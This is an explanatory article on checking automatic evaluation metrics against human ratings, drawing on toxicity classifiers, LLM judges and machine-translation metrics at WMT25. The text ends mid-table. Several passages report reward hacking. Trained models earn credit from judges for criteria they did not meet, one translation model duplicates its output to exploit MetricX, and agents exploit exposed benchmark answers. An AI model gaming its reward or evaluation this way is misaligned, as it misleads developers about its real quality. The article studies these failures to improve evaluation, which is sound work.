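# Validating Held-Out Evaluation Metrics Against Human Judgements

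## What is a held-out metric, and why check it against human judgements?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. When a question has one right answer, a benchmark can mark systems against an answer key. There is no key for properties like the quality of a translation, the helpfulness of medical advice or the toxicity of a forum post, so researchers often use an automatic metric, which is a program, frequently a trained model, that takes an output and returns a score. A metric is held out if it played no part in training, selecting or steering the systems it scores. If a benchmark's designers treat the metric's scores as the truth about those systems, its errors pass into every result, so researchers check such metrics against human judgements.

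In a hypothetical example, a research team runs a simulated internet forum where fifty language-model agents write posts and reply to one another. The team trains the agents by reinforcement learning, adjusting them to earn a higher reward, which is the number of replies their posts attract. A model called a toxicity classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic it appears. The agents never see these scores, and the team never uses them to choose between versions of the agents. The classifier flags 4% of posts as toxic before training and 10% after. The team concludes that "these agents became more toxic".

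Real experiments come close to this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models to win over a simulated audience, then used a different model, GPT-4o, to check their output for harmful content. On a social media task, the audience preferred one trained version of Qwen to the untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, while the share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training also raised Llama's win rate, but the share of its posts flagged as disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

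A reward for replies would not obviously favour toxic posts, either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network of language-model agents and found that agents with at least one toxic post attracted more engagement overall than the rest. Yet 80% of those agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. The forum team had to measure what its agents had learned because it could not work that out from the reward alone.

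In principle, people could rate every post. Suppose 50 agents each write 200 posts before training and 200 after, for a total of 20,000. Three raters spending thirty seconds on each post would need 500 hours. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was free and returned a score in a tenth of a second. At that speed, the whole job would take about half an hour. An automatic measure is also repeatable, since a fixed version usually gives the same text the same score next year, but that advantage disappears if its owner retrains it without notice, as Jigsaw did. The choices of benchmark designers reflect these advantages. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 13.0% used human ratings even in part, compared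 with 81.3% for exact matching with a correct answer and 17.1% for an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs.

### Proxy metric, held-out metric and human reference

The number of replies is the forum's proxy metric, the measure a system is optimised for in place of what people want, which here might be lively conversation. The toxicity classifier is the held-out metric. To find out whether it can trust the classifier, the team needs a human reference, a set of human ratings to compare it with, such as the labels that several people give to a sample of 1,000 posts.

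*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer medical and science questions, with separate graders for training and evaluation. A single LLM judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and its marks supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models graded the answers only for evaluation. The panel members agreed with human graders about as much as human graders agree with one another, but the paper still describes the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

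| Case | Proxy metric | Held-out metric | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forum | Replies to a post | Toxicity classifier | Ratings of 1,000 posts |
| El and Zou | Choices of a simulated audience | GPT-4o checks for harmful content | Annotations of 100 examples |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Marks from one LLM judge | Panel of three stronger LLM judges | Medical and science graders |

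A metric's place in this table depends on how it is used, so it can change. If the forum team started penalising its agents for high toxicity scores, the classifier would become part of the proxy with no change to its code. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models, which supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, do the same job as evaluation metrics because both score the quality of generated text. He nevertheless concludes that neither can replace the other.

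The reason is Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern (1997) helped to popularise this phrase in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities. A proxy may follow the real goal well enough in ordinary cases, but a system optimised to maximise the proxy will also find cases where the two diverge. The damage varies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. They show that increasing the proxy can still increase the goal when the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, but can drive the goal to its minimum when the discrepancy is prone to extreme values.

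### What holding a metric out protects against

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed this during training. They used a cheap LLM judge's scores as the reward for training a model. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the same answers to a set of difficult medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Anyone who saw only the training judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

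The stronger judge could reveal the problem because the model had never trained against it, but its scores could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the curves and do not interpret the size of the gap between the judges. A judge that is always too harsh by the same amount would lower its whole curve but could not make it bend downwards. They concede that this reasoning fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the model changes, and they also looked for other evidence, including which criteria the weaker judge wrongly credited.

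The same concern applies to the forum. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality, which for the classifier means true toxicity, cannot be observed. Suppose the classifier tends to score slang too high. If the agents use as much slang after training as before, this bias roughly cancels out of the comparison. But agents trained to get replies may well learn to write more casually. The share of posts flagged as toxic would then rise even though the posts were no ruder and the agents never had access to the classifier. People would have to read posts from before and after training to discover the mistake.

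Holding out a metric doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In one comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges using the training rubrics preferred the trained model, while strong judges without them preferred the version from before training. The trained model did better on completeness, which the rubrics rewarded, and worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The rubric-based judges had taken no part in training, but they missed the same problems because they used the same rubrics.

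### What agreement with people protects against

Human ratings can reveal biases of this kind in the outputs that people rated, but they are much less informative about the outputs a system produces once it is rewarded for scoring well on the metric.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with the majority vote of the stronger panel, which stands in for people here. The weaker judge they chose, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. They then trained a model against this judge and, at each checkpoint, measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. That share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, which had about 92% agreement at the start, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science,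 with no upward trend. High initial agreement is therefore worth having, but even the better judge kept giving credit for criteria that the panel unanimously rejected.

Both safeguards are needed, and the field of machine translation has institutions that provide them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released automatic scores for an annual translation competition in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that the scores might favour systems that use automatic metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, a form of metric interference, and that a human ranking would supersede the scores.

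### The vocabulary of measurement

Toxicity is a construct, meaning a property that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how social scientists narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition before building an instrument to measure it. The forum team has to decide, for instance, whether "toxic" means insulting another user or driving people out of a discussion. The second definition fits badly with a forum where insults attract replies.

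The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes reliability as the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated. If two raters routinely disagree about the same forum posts, or one rater changes her mind within a week, the human judgements have low reliability.

The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A metric can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The forum's classifier might be adequate for deciding which posts a moderator should read first but unfit to show that training made the agents more toxic. Reliability is not enough to establish validity, because a classifier can give the same wrong score every time.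 Agreement with raters is one of several kinds of validity evidence. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence that they measured the intended construct.

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of toxic posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-toxic posts that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the forum's raters judge 100 of their 1,000 posts to be toxic. If the classifier flags 80 of those 100 and leaves 873 of the other 900 unflagged, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 97%. A classifier with 97% specificity will still flag about 3% of posts on a forum with no toxic posts, and the team's figure before training was only 4%.

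El and Zou report that their check for posts that encourage unsafe behaviour caught six of ten harmful examples and wrongly flagged none of ten harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten examples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

The forum team can check whether the classifier and the raters agree at two levels. At the item level, they agree if they judge individual posts the same way. At the system level, they agree if they identify the same version of the agents as more toxic on average, and the team's conclusion is a claim at this level. Gehrmann notes that a metric that succeeds at one level does not always succeed at the other. A classifier can misjudge many posts and still rank the two versions correctly if its mistakes are spread evenly between them. It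 can also judge nearly every post correctly and still rank the versions wrongly if most of its mistakes fall on one of them.

### What "these agents became more toxic" depends on

The rise from 4% to 10% is a fact about the classifier's output. To turn it into a fact about the agents, the team needs all of the following to hold:

- a. The definition of toxicity is explicit, and it suits a forum of this kind.
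- b. The raters are suitable people to apply that definition, and they apply it consistently.
- c. The classifier agrees with the raters closely enough, at the level the claim requires.
- d. The team has corrected the two percentages for posts that the classifier missed or wrongly flagged.
- e. The cut-off, the score above which a post counts as toxic, is defensible, and the team did not pick it because it gave a striking result.
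- f. The classifier's accuracy carries over to the agents' own posts, including those they wrote after training.

Some study designs avoid one of these conditions. *LCO* (2026), a study of safer language-model agents, used Perspective API to test whether an agent's tweets grow more toxic as it keeps revising them. For each series of tweets, it computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in which the later tweet scored higher, minus the number in which it scored lower, divided by the total number of pairs. This method needs no cut-off because it uses only the order of the scores. The other problems remain, especially the risk that the classifier is reacting to a change in style that comes with repeated revision.

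The last condition is easy to overlook when the human reference consists of posts by people. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared thirty runs of a simulated technology forum with matched samples from Voat, a real Reddit-like site. The simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as the real ones, while the simulated comments were about 0.85 times as toxic. If people had checked a toxicity classifier mainly on Voat comments, they would not have closely examined its errors on opening posts, which contain much more of the toxicity on the simulated forum.

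## When is a metric truly beyond the reach of the systems it scores?

The forum team kept its toxicity classifier out of the reward, but a metric can also influence a system when developers use it to filter training data, pick the best of several candidate outputs, or decide which version of the system to keep. Using a second metric with the same flaws for any of these purposes can affect the first metric's scores in much the same way. Being held out is therefore a matter of degree. Machine translation has the best evidence on how much each kind of influence matters, because its developers constantly reuse the field's metrics, and its annual competition, WMT, collects human ratings to check those metrics against.

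### How a metric enters a system's outputs

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, put these cases into a short formalism. Normally a metric M takes a source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r written by a person, and returns an estimate of quality:

q = M(x, h(x), r)

Under metric interference, a metric M′ has helped to determine the translation:

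q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or another metric that shares its quirks. Either way, the score now partly reflects how well the output suits the metric. On the forum, x would be the thread so far, h(x) would be an agent's reply, and M would be the toxicity classifier. There would be no reference text.

Interference is direct when a metric chooses among finished outputs while the system is in use. It is indirect when the metric acts through the system's weights, θ, because it selected the training data or supplied the reward:

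q = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and they tested one case of each kind.

For the indirect case, they trained four copies of a small language model, Gemma-2B, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of ten million. One copy got a random sample. The other three got the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX respectively, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. On English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection got the best score on that metric. On CometKiwi, for instance, that model scored 72.99, compared with 72.08 for the model trained on MetricX's selection and 67.79 for the one trained on the random sample.

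Most of that improvement was probably real, because CometKiwi's selection also raised the score on chrF, a simple count of the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, from 24.36 to 26.57. Metrics also did not always give the higher score to the model trained on their own selection. On the other three language pairs, XCOMET scored the model trained on CometKiwi's selection higher, for example by 69.72 to 63.00 on English to German. Filtering seems to create a bias that a large difference in quality can outweigh, so the bias is a problem mainly when two systems are close in quality.

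The test of the direct case used minimum Bayes risk decoding. The translation model Tower-v2-7B wrote 20 candidate translations of each text. A metric then scored each candidate, using the others as references, and the system returned the one with the highest average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step. The table gives the results for English to Chinese. COMET and BLEURT are two more neural metrics, and BLEU counts shared word sequences.

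| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | COMET chooses | BLEURT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

A developer who looked only at COMET would report a clear success. A lead of more than one COMET point ordinarily suggests that people would prefer the winner more than 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high under interference. A developer who looked only at chrF would report a failure, which could be wrong too, since chrF penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference. In an earlier study, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), people usually preferred outputs that metrics had chosen to ordinary ones, but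 the learned metrics did not always identify the best system. Choosing outputs with a metric therefore often does improve translations, but that metric's scores are a poor measure of how much.

### Why switching to another metric may not help

Choosing translations with one metric can also raise their scores on others, so evaluating with a different metric is not a complete remedy. In the table, choosing translations with COMET also raised their CometKiwi and XCOMET scores, although neither metric was used in the selection. BLEURT scores fell slightly on English to Chinese, but on the other three language pairs, choosing with either COMET or BLEURT raised scores on the other.

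To see whether such gains were inflated, Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, with no metric used to produce the translations, COMET and chrF scores changed in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. When they used COMET to choose the outputs, about a third of texts moved into the group where COMET improved and chrF got worse. Translations that were no better on chrF still tended to gain on COMET. Choosing outputs with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less strongly. A comparison with human scores from the 2024 competition showed the same kind of distortion, so the disagreement was not just due to a weakness of chrF.

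The same happened with LLM judges. On Chinese to English, using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose translations raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the score from another judge, InstructScore. But it lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Two metrics should correlate to some extent, because both are supposed to track quality. The problem arises when both also reward things that people don't value. Neural translation metrics are likely to share such flaws, because they often have similar architectures and training data. A high correlation between two metrics cannot by itself distinguish shared accuracy from shared error.

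Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, a correction that estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been if it still had its usual relationship with other metrics. They collect translations from systems that did not use COMET and train a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the scores of several other metrics. They then apply the random forest to the suspect system's translations. If a translation has a COMET score of 95, but its scores on the other metrics normally go with a COMET score of about 88, the adjusted score is close to 88. The method needs no human ratings.

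The test of MINTADJUST covered eleven language pairs from the 2024 competition, where a version of Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its outputs. Automatic metrics ranked that system first on every pair, but people did not. Each metric was scored on how well it reproduced people's ranking of pairs of systems, with 1 as a perfect score. MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET 0.8277, which is no practical difference. Against the strongest rival systems the gap was larger, with MINTADJUST at 0.6846 and COMET at 0.6775. XCOMET and MetricX, which a cautious evaluator might have used instead of COMET, did slightly worse than COMET in both comparisons.

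The best variant reached 0.8656. It used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and it learned from all the other systems in the competition. But it was identified as the best using the same human ratings that it was scored against, so 0.8656 may be too high. Results also varied by language. On English to Ukrainian, the main version scored 0.7154, well below COMET's 0.8138.

An outside evaluator may not be able to apply the correction, because it requires knowing which metric interfered and having comparable systems that the metric did not influence. The other metrics' scores are also somewhat inflated for the suspect system, so the random forest starts from biased inputs. When the only inputs were word- and character-matching metrics, which should be the least contaminated, accuracy dropped to between 0.60 and 0.65.

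### When the metric is the reward

Neither experiment covered reinforcement learning, which can push a system much further towards a metric than a choice among 20 candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic study of how far this can go before it makes the system worse, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

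They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling (write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest): R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains and β the later losses. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held for values up to 60,000.

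The gold measure was held out from the optimisation, but it was still a model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies because it stands in for human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. Within the experiment, its scores are true by definition. The curves therefore show how a proxy diverges from its gold model, but they cannot reveal a flaw that both share. A shared flaw is a real possibility, since both used the GPT-3 architecture and the proxies had learned from the gold model's choices.

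Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with models from different families. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama, supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies built on Qwen with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks a loss. More data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by a factor of only about 1.4. Better proxies postpone the point at which a proxy stops being informative, but developers still need something else to tell them when they have reached it. In this study too, that something was a model.

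Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, did check with people. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few existing translations, so they used MetricX, which can score a translation without a reference, as a reward. When it was the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, because MetricX does not check which language the user asked for. A much smaller model exploited another weakness. MetricX can also score against a reference, which comes after the translation in its input, and the model learned to write every translation twice so that the second copy would be treated as the reference.

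This interference was indirect, and it ruined the system. The damage depends both on whether the metric influences the system directly or indirectly and on how much optimisation happens by that route.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a language check and a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up. They then evaluated the new system with several measures that differ in their distance from the reward:

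- a. MetricX itself, now with access to references and a penalty for the wrong language. It is not held out at all.
- b. XCOMET, a separate metric with some of the same weaknesses.
- c. A judge based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the reward. Its average score for one model rose from 57.25 to 67.03.
- d. People, who compared that model's translations from before and after training. They preferred the new ones in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada, and the old ones in about 24% and 10%.

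The human comparison covers only two of more than 1,400 language directions, but it supports the Gemini judge's conclusion that the improvement was real.

### When developers choose between versions

Liu and colleagues also had to choose a weight for the word-matching score in the reward. They trained six versions with weights from 0 to 25. On the validation texts, a weight of 0 scored best on MetricX, 5 on XCOMET, and 20 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages. They chose 20 because they thought training might have inflated the neural metrics' scores.

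That was a sensible decision, but it made spBLEU less independent. If six versions are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the highest score will average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Liu and colleagues reported results on separate test texts, which removes this luck but not any lasting tendency of spBLEU to score a certain style of translation higher. They had also used spBLEU to decide which language directions to train on. Choosing among six versions is very weak optimisation compared with thousands of reward updates, so the effect is probably small. But it grows with each version a team tries, and teams rarely report that number.

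Developers may not know which metrics have shaped their system. Gehrmann writes that metrics commonly generate training data for reward models and that researchers pay little attention to which metrics they use. He describes BLEURT's history as typical. Researchers introduced it in 2020, tested it at WMT the same year, and were trying it as a reward by 2021. A good validation result makes a metric attractive as a training signal, but once developers train on the metric, the validation is much less informative about their systems.

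### The 2025 translation competition

Before the human ratings were in, Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems in the 2025 edition of WMT with a combined score called AutoRank. For most language pairs it was the average of five rescaled scores, from MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which both used a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. The organisers hoped that a mixture would be harder to game, but they warned in the same document that neural metrics tend to agree with one another and that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

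Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people placed it in a statistical tie for first in two of those 15 pairs, Korean and Italian. In the other 13, they rated at least one other entrant significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human ratings, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs.

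The table shows how much the gap varied. All eight pairs are translations from English, and AutoRank ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all of them. Human translations were ranked alongside the systems, and a range such as 2–4 means that the ratings could not separate those places. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for Korean, where they count errors and 0 is perfect.

| Into | Place according to people | Human score | Best score in the pair |
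|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −1.9 (human translation) |
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GemTrans) |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 87.5 (human translation) |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 89.2 (human translation) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 78.5 (human translation) |

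Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system in most of these languages. It was the best in ten language pairs among the "constrained" entries, which had to use public data and models of at most 20 billion parameters. The automatic ranking overstated its quality, slightly for Chinese and greatly for Egyptian Arabic.

The organisers write that the discrepancy "may be due to" the system's training signals, which were XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with the model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET, and GEMBA with two other models. Strictly, then, every metric in the ranking was held out, but if the organisers are right, the discrepancy arose because some were too similar to the training metrics. The organisers saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs. But nobody has trained the same system without those rewards to see whether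 the gap disappears, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison like the decoding experiment.

Interference probably does not fully explain the Egyptian Arabic results. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety. Metrics that work without a reference would probably miss this error, because they usually receive no information about the target language. The paper does not say how much the error affected Shy-hunyuan-MT's score, but other systems had the same pattern. Algharb and Wenyiil ranked at or near second and third on AutoRank, but people gave them scores of 3.2 and 1.4.

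The separate scores from the preliminary ranking support this reading. All three neural metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above GPT-4.1, which people rated at 77.0. XCOMET, for example, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, reversed the order, with 75.0 out of 100 for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 84.1 for GPT-4.1. It may have favoured its own translations, but it also scored Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Command A above Shy-hunyuan-MT, and people rated all three far higher too. Its score for Shy-hunyuan-MT was still much too high, since people considered those translations almost worthless.

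The organisers did not trust neural metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they used only chrF++, a variant of chrF. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT far down the list, and people agreed, scoring it 1.7 compared with 94.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked it first, but people ranked it sixth with a score of 4.8, and no system scored above 9.8. chrF++ had no reported role in training the system, so the Maasai result looks like an ordinary error by a crude metric.

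### How far is the forum's classifier held out?

The forum team can check each possible route, both for its classifier and for any closely related one.

| Route | Question | Answer for the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among outputs | Does a toxicity filter block or replace posts before they appear? | Not in the team's code, but a company hosting the model may run one |
| Reward | Does a toxicity score affect the reward? | Not openly, but the agents that reply may have learned to ignore toxic posts |
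| Training data | Did anyone filter the model's training data for toxicity? | Unknown; the model's developer may have |
| Choice of version | Did anyone look at toxicity scores before deciding when to stop training? | No |
| Access during the test | Can the agents read the scores or call the classifier? | No |

The last question matters most for agents that can use files and tools. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found agents exploiting exposed answers and scoring weaknesses in several existing benchmarks. Agents can do this even if the scorer was not used in training.

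A relative of the classifier is any tool that was trained on the same labelled posts, builds on the same base model or uses the same definition of toxicity. If the filter in the first row were an older version of the team's classifier, the team would be in much the same position as the WMT organisers. The posts that got through would be the ones this family of classifiers tends to miss.

Given these answers, the team can say that it held the classifier out of its own training and decisions, but not that the classifier is independent of the language model the team started from. Developers sometimes filter language models for toxicity, which would probably lower the scores both before and after training. This would not necessarily create a false rise, but it could change the size of a real one.

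The likely direction of the error also matters. Developers who optimise against a toxicity classifier want low scores, so this optimisation usually makes a system look less toxic than it is. That would be a serious objection if the team had claimed that its agents became safer, but it is a weaker one because the team claimed that they became more toxic.

Tracing routes depends on what developers disclose, so the team should also look for distortion directly. Pombal and colleagues did this by checking whether COMET scores rose on translations that were no better by another measure. The team could have people label 500 posts from before training and 500 from after, without telling them which are which, and then check how many of the posts labelled non-toxic the classifier flags. If it flags 3% in both groups, there is no sign that its false alarm rate has changed. If it flags 3% before and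 8% after, nearly five points of the six-point rise could be false alarms. The check would not show whether interference or another change, such as more slang, caused the increase, but in either case the team could no longer use the raw percentages to measure how much more toxic its agents had become.

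## Whose judgements should serve as the reference, and how reliable are they?

The forum team checks for false alarms by having people label which posts are toxic. If those people misread slang or disagree about what counts as an insult, a mismatch between their labels and the classifier's may not be a classifier error. The team therefore has to choose its raters carefully, tell them what to look for and measure how consistent their labels are.

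### Building a human reference

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. To choose a word for the survey, they first ran a pilot asking people what they look for in a "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic" comment. People understood "toxic" most broadly, and some applied it to off-topic comments, so a survey about "hateful" comments would have produced a different reference.

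Kumar and colleagues used a second pilot to help decide how many people should rate each comment. Ten people rated each of 200 comments. The average of the first two ratings was within 10% of the ten-person average for 37% of comments, and the average of the first five was that close for 78%. They settled on five. However, this test overstates the accuracy of small panels, because the first five ratings make up half of the ten-person average they are compared with.

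Toxic comments are rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers instead scored 549,058 comments with Perspective API and sampled more heavily from the score ranges where pilot raters disagreed most. Comments scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 made up 20% of the final set, and those below 0.1 only 5%. This gives more information about difficult cases for the same money, but researchers must reweight the results to estimate a classifier's error rate on an ordinary forum. To catch careless raters, they asked people at the end which term the survey had used.

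For the 2025 translation competition, Kocmi and colleagues dropped the usual attention checks, which were expensive and unreliable. Instead, they gave every annotator in a language the same control task, about an hour long, to measure how harsh each annotator was and how well they agreed. In most languages, two annotators scored each of the other segments, marking errors before giving a score from 0 to 100. The organisers used only the half of the source texts that had produced the most varied translations, because near-identical translations give little evidence of which system is better.

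With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) describes a method for choosing the balance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the usual three to five raters per item were too few for reliable results and that at least ten were needed, although a total of about 1,000 ratings could be enough if researchers divided them well. Evaluations based on a majority vote needed many items with fewer raters on each. Even ten raters may be too few in some cases. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation assigned separate groups of raters to separate batches.

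The forum team mainly wants to know what share of posts is toxic, so it should probably spend its money on many posts with a few raters each. If it wanted to know how opinions on particular posts are split, it would need many more raters per post.

### How the choice of raters changes the verdict

WMT's 2020 human ratings for Chinese to English came from crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference translation rather than the Chinese original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate many of the same translations. The professionals could see the whole source document and marked every error, up to five per segment. A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points and a minor error 1 point. Three professionals rated each segment without knowing which system had produced the translation, and each saw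 the systems in a different random order.

The system rankings from the two sets of ratings were negatively correlated. WMT's raters had placed a human translation last of nine, while the professionals placed it second of ten, behind only another human translation. On English to German, a human translation that deliberately moved away from the wording of an existing reference came last in the original ratings but third with the professionals, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

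Several things differed between the two studies, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. On Chinese to English, the crowd ranked the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked them first and second. Expertise is the most likely reason, although each segment also received three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd. The second group of professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order as the error annotators had, which is a good reason to trust the experts' ranking.

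The new ratings also changed the ranking of the metrics. The table shows their average rank correlation with each set of human scores for Chinese to English.

| Metrics | Original WMT ratings | Expert error annotation |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| Simple baselines, such as BLEU and chrF | 0.514 | 0.343 |

Metrics that match words and characters did better than the average metric when judged against the original ratings, but worse when judged against the experts' ratings. None of the four averages is statistically significant, because there were so few systems to rank, and the simple metrics did about as well as the rest on English to German. Even so, the result suggests one way that poor human ratings can favour a poor metric. The crowd workers had judged translations by comparing them with a reference translation, as BLEU and chrF do.

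Experts also differ in how harshly they score. On Chinese-to-English translation, the harshest of the six professionals gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they had similar workloads. This had little effect on the comparison between systems because each rater scored all ten versions of any document they received. The forum team should likewise give every rater the same mix of posts from before and after training. If a harsh rater saw mostly later posts, the agents would seem to have become more toxic.

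Freitag and colleagues also estimated how many ratings each system needed for a reliable ranking. With one rating per sentence, reaching an expected rank correlation of 0.9 with the full study required 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. The ratings were more informative when spread over many documents, with three consecutive sentences from each.

### How well annotators agree

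Kocmi and colleagues used the control tasks to calculate how closely annotators' scores correlated, except for two language pairs that had only one annotator. The table shows six of these correlations alongside the range of average scores that people gave the systems and human translations in each language.

| English into | Annotators | Correlation between annotators | Lowest and highest average score |
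|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 and 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 and 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 and 87.5 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 and 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 and 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 and 9.8 |

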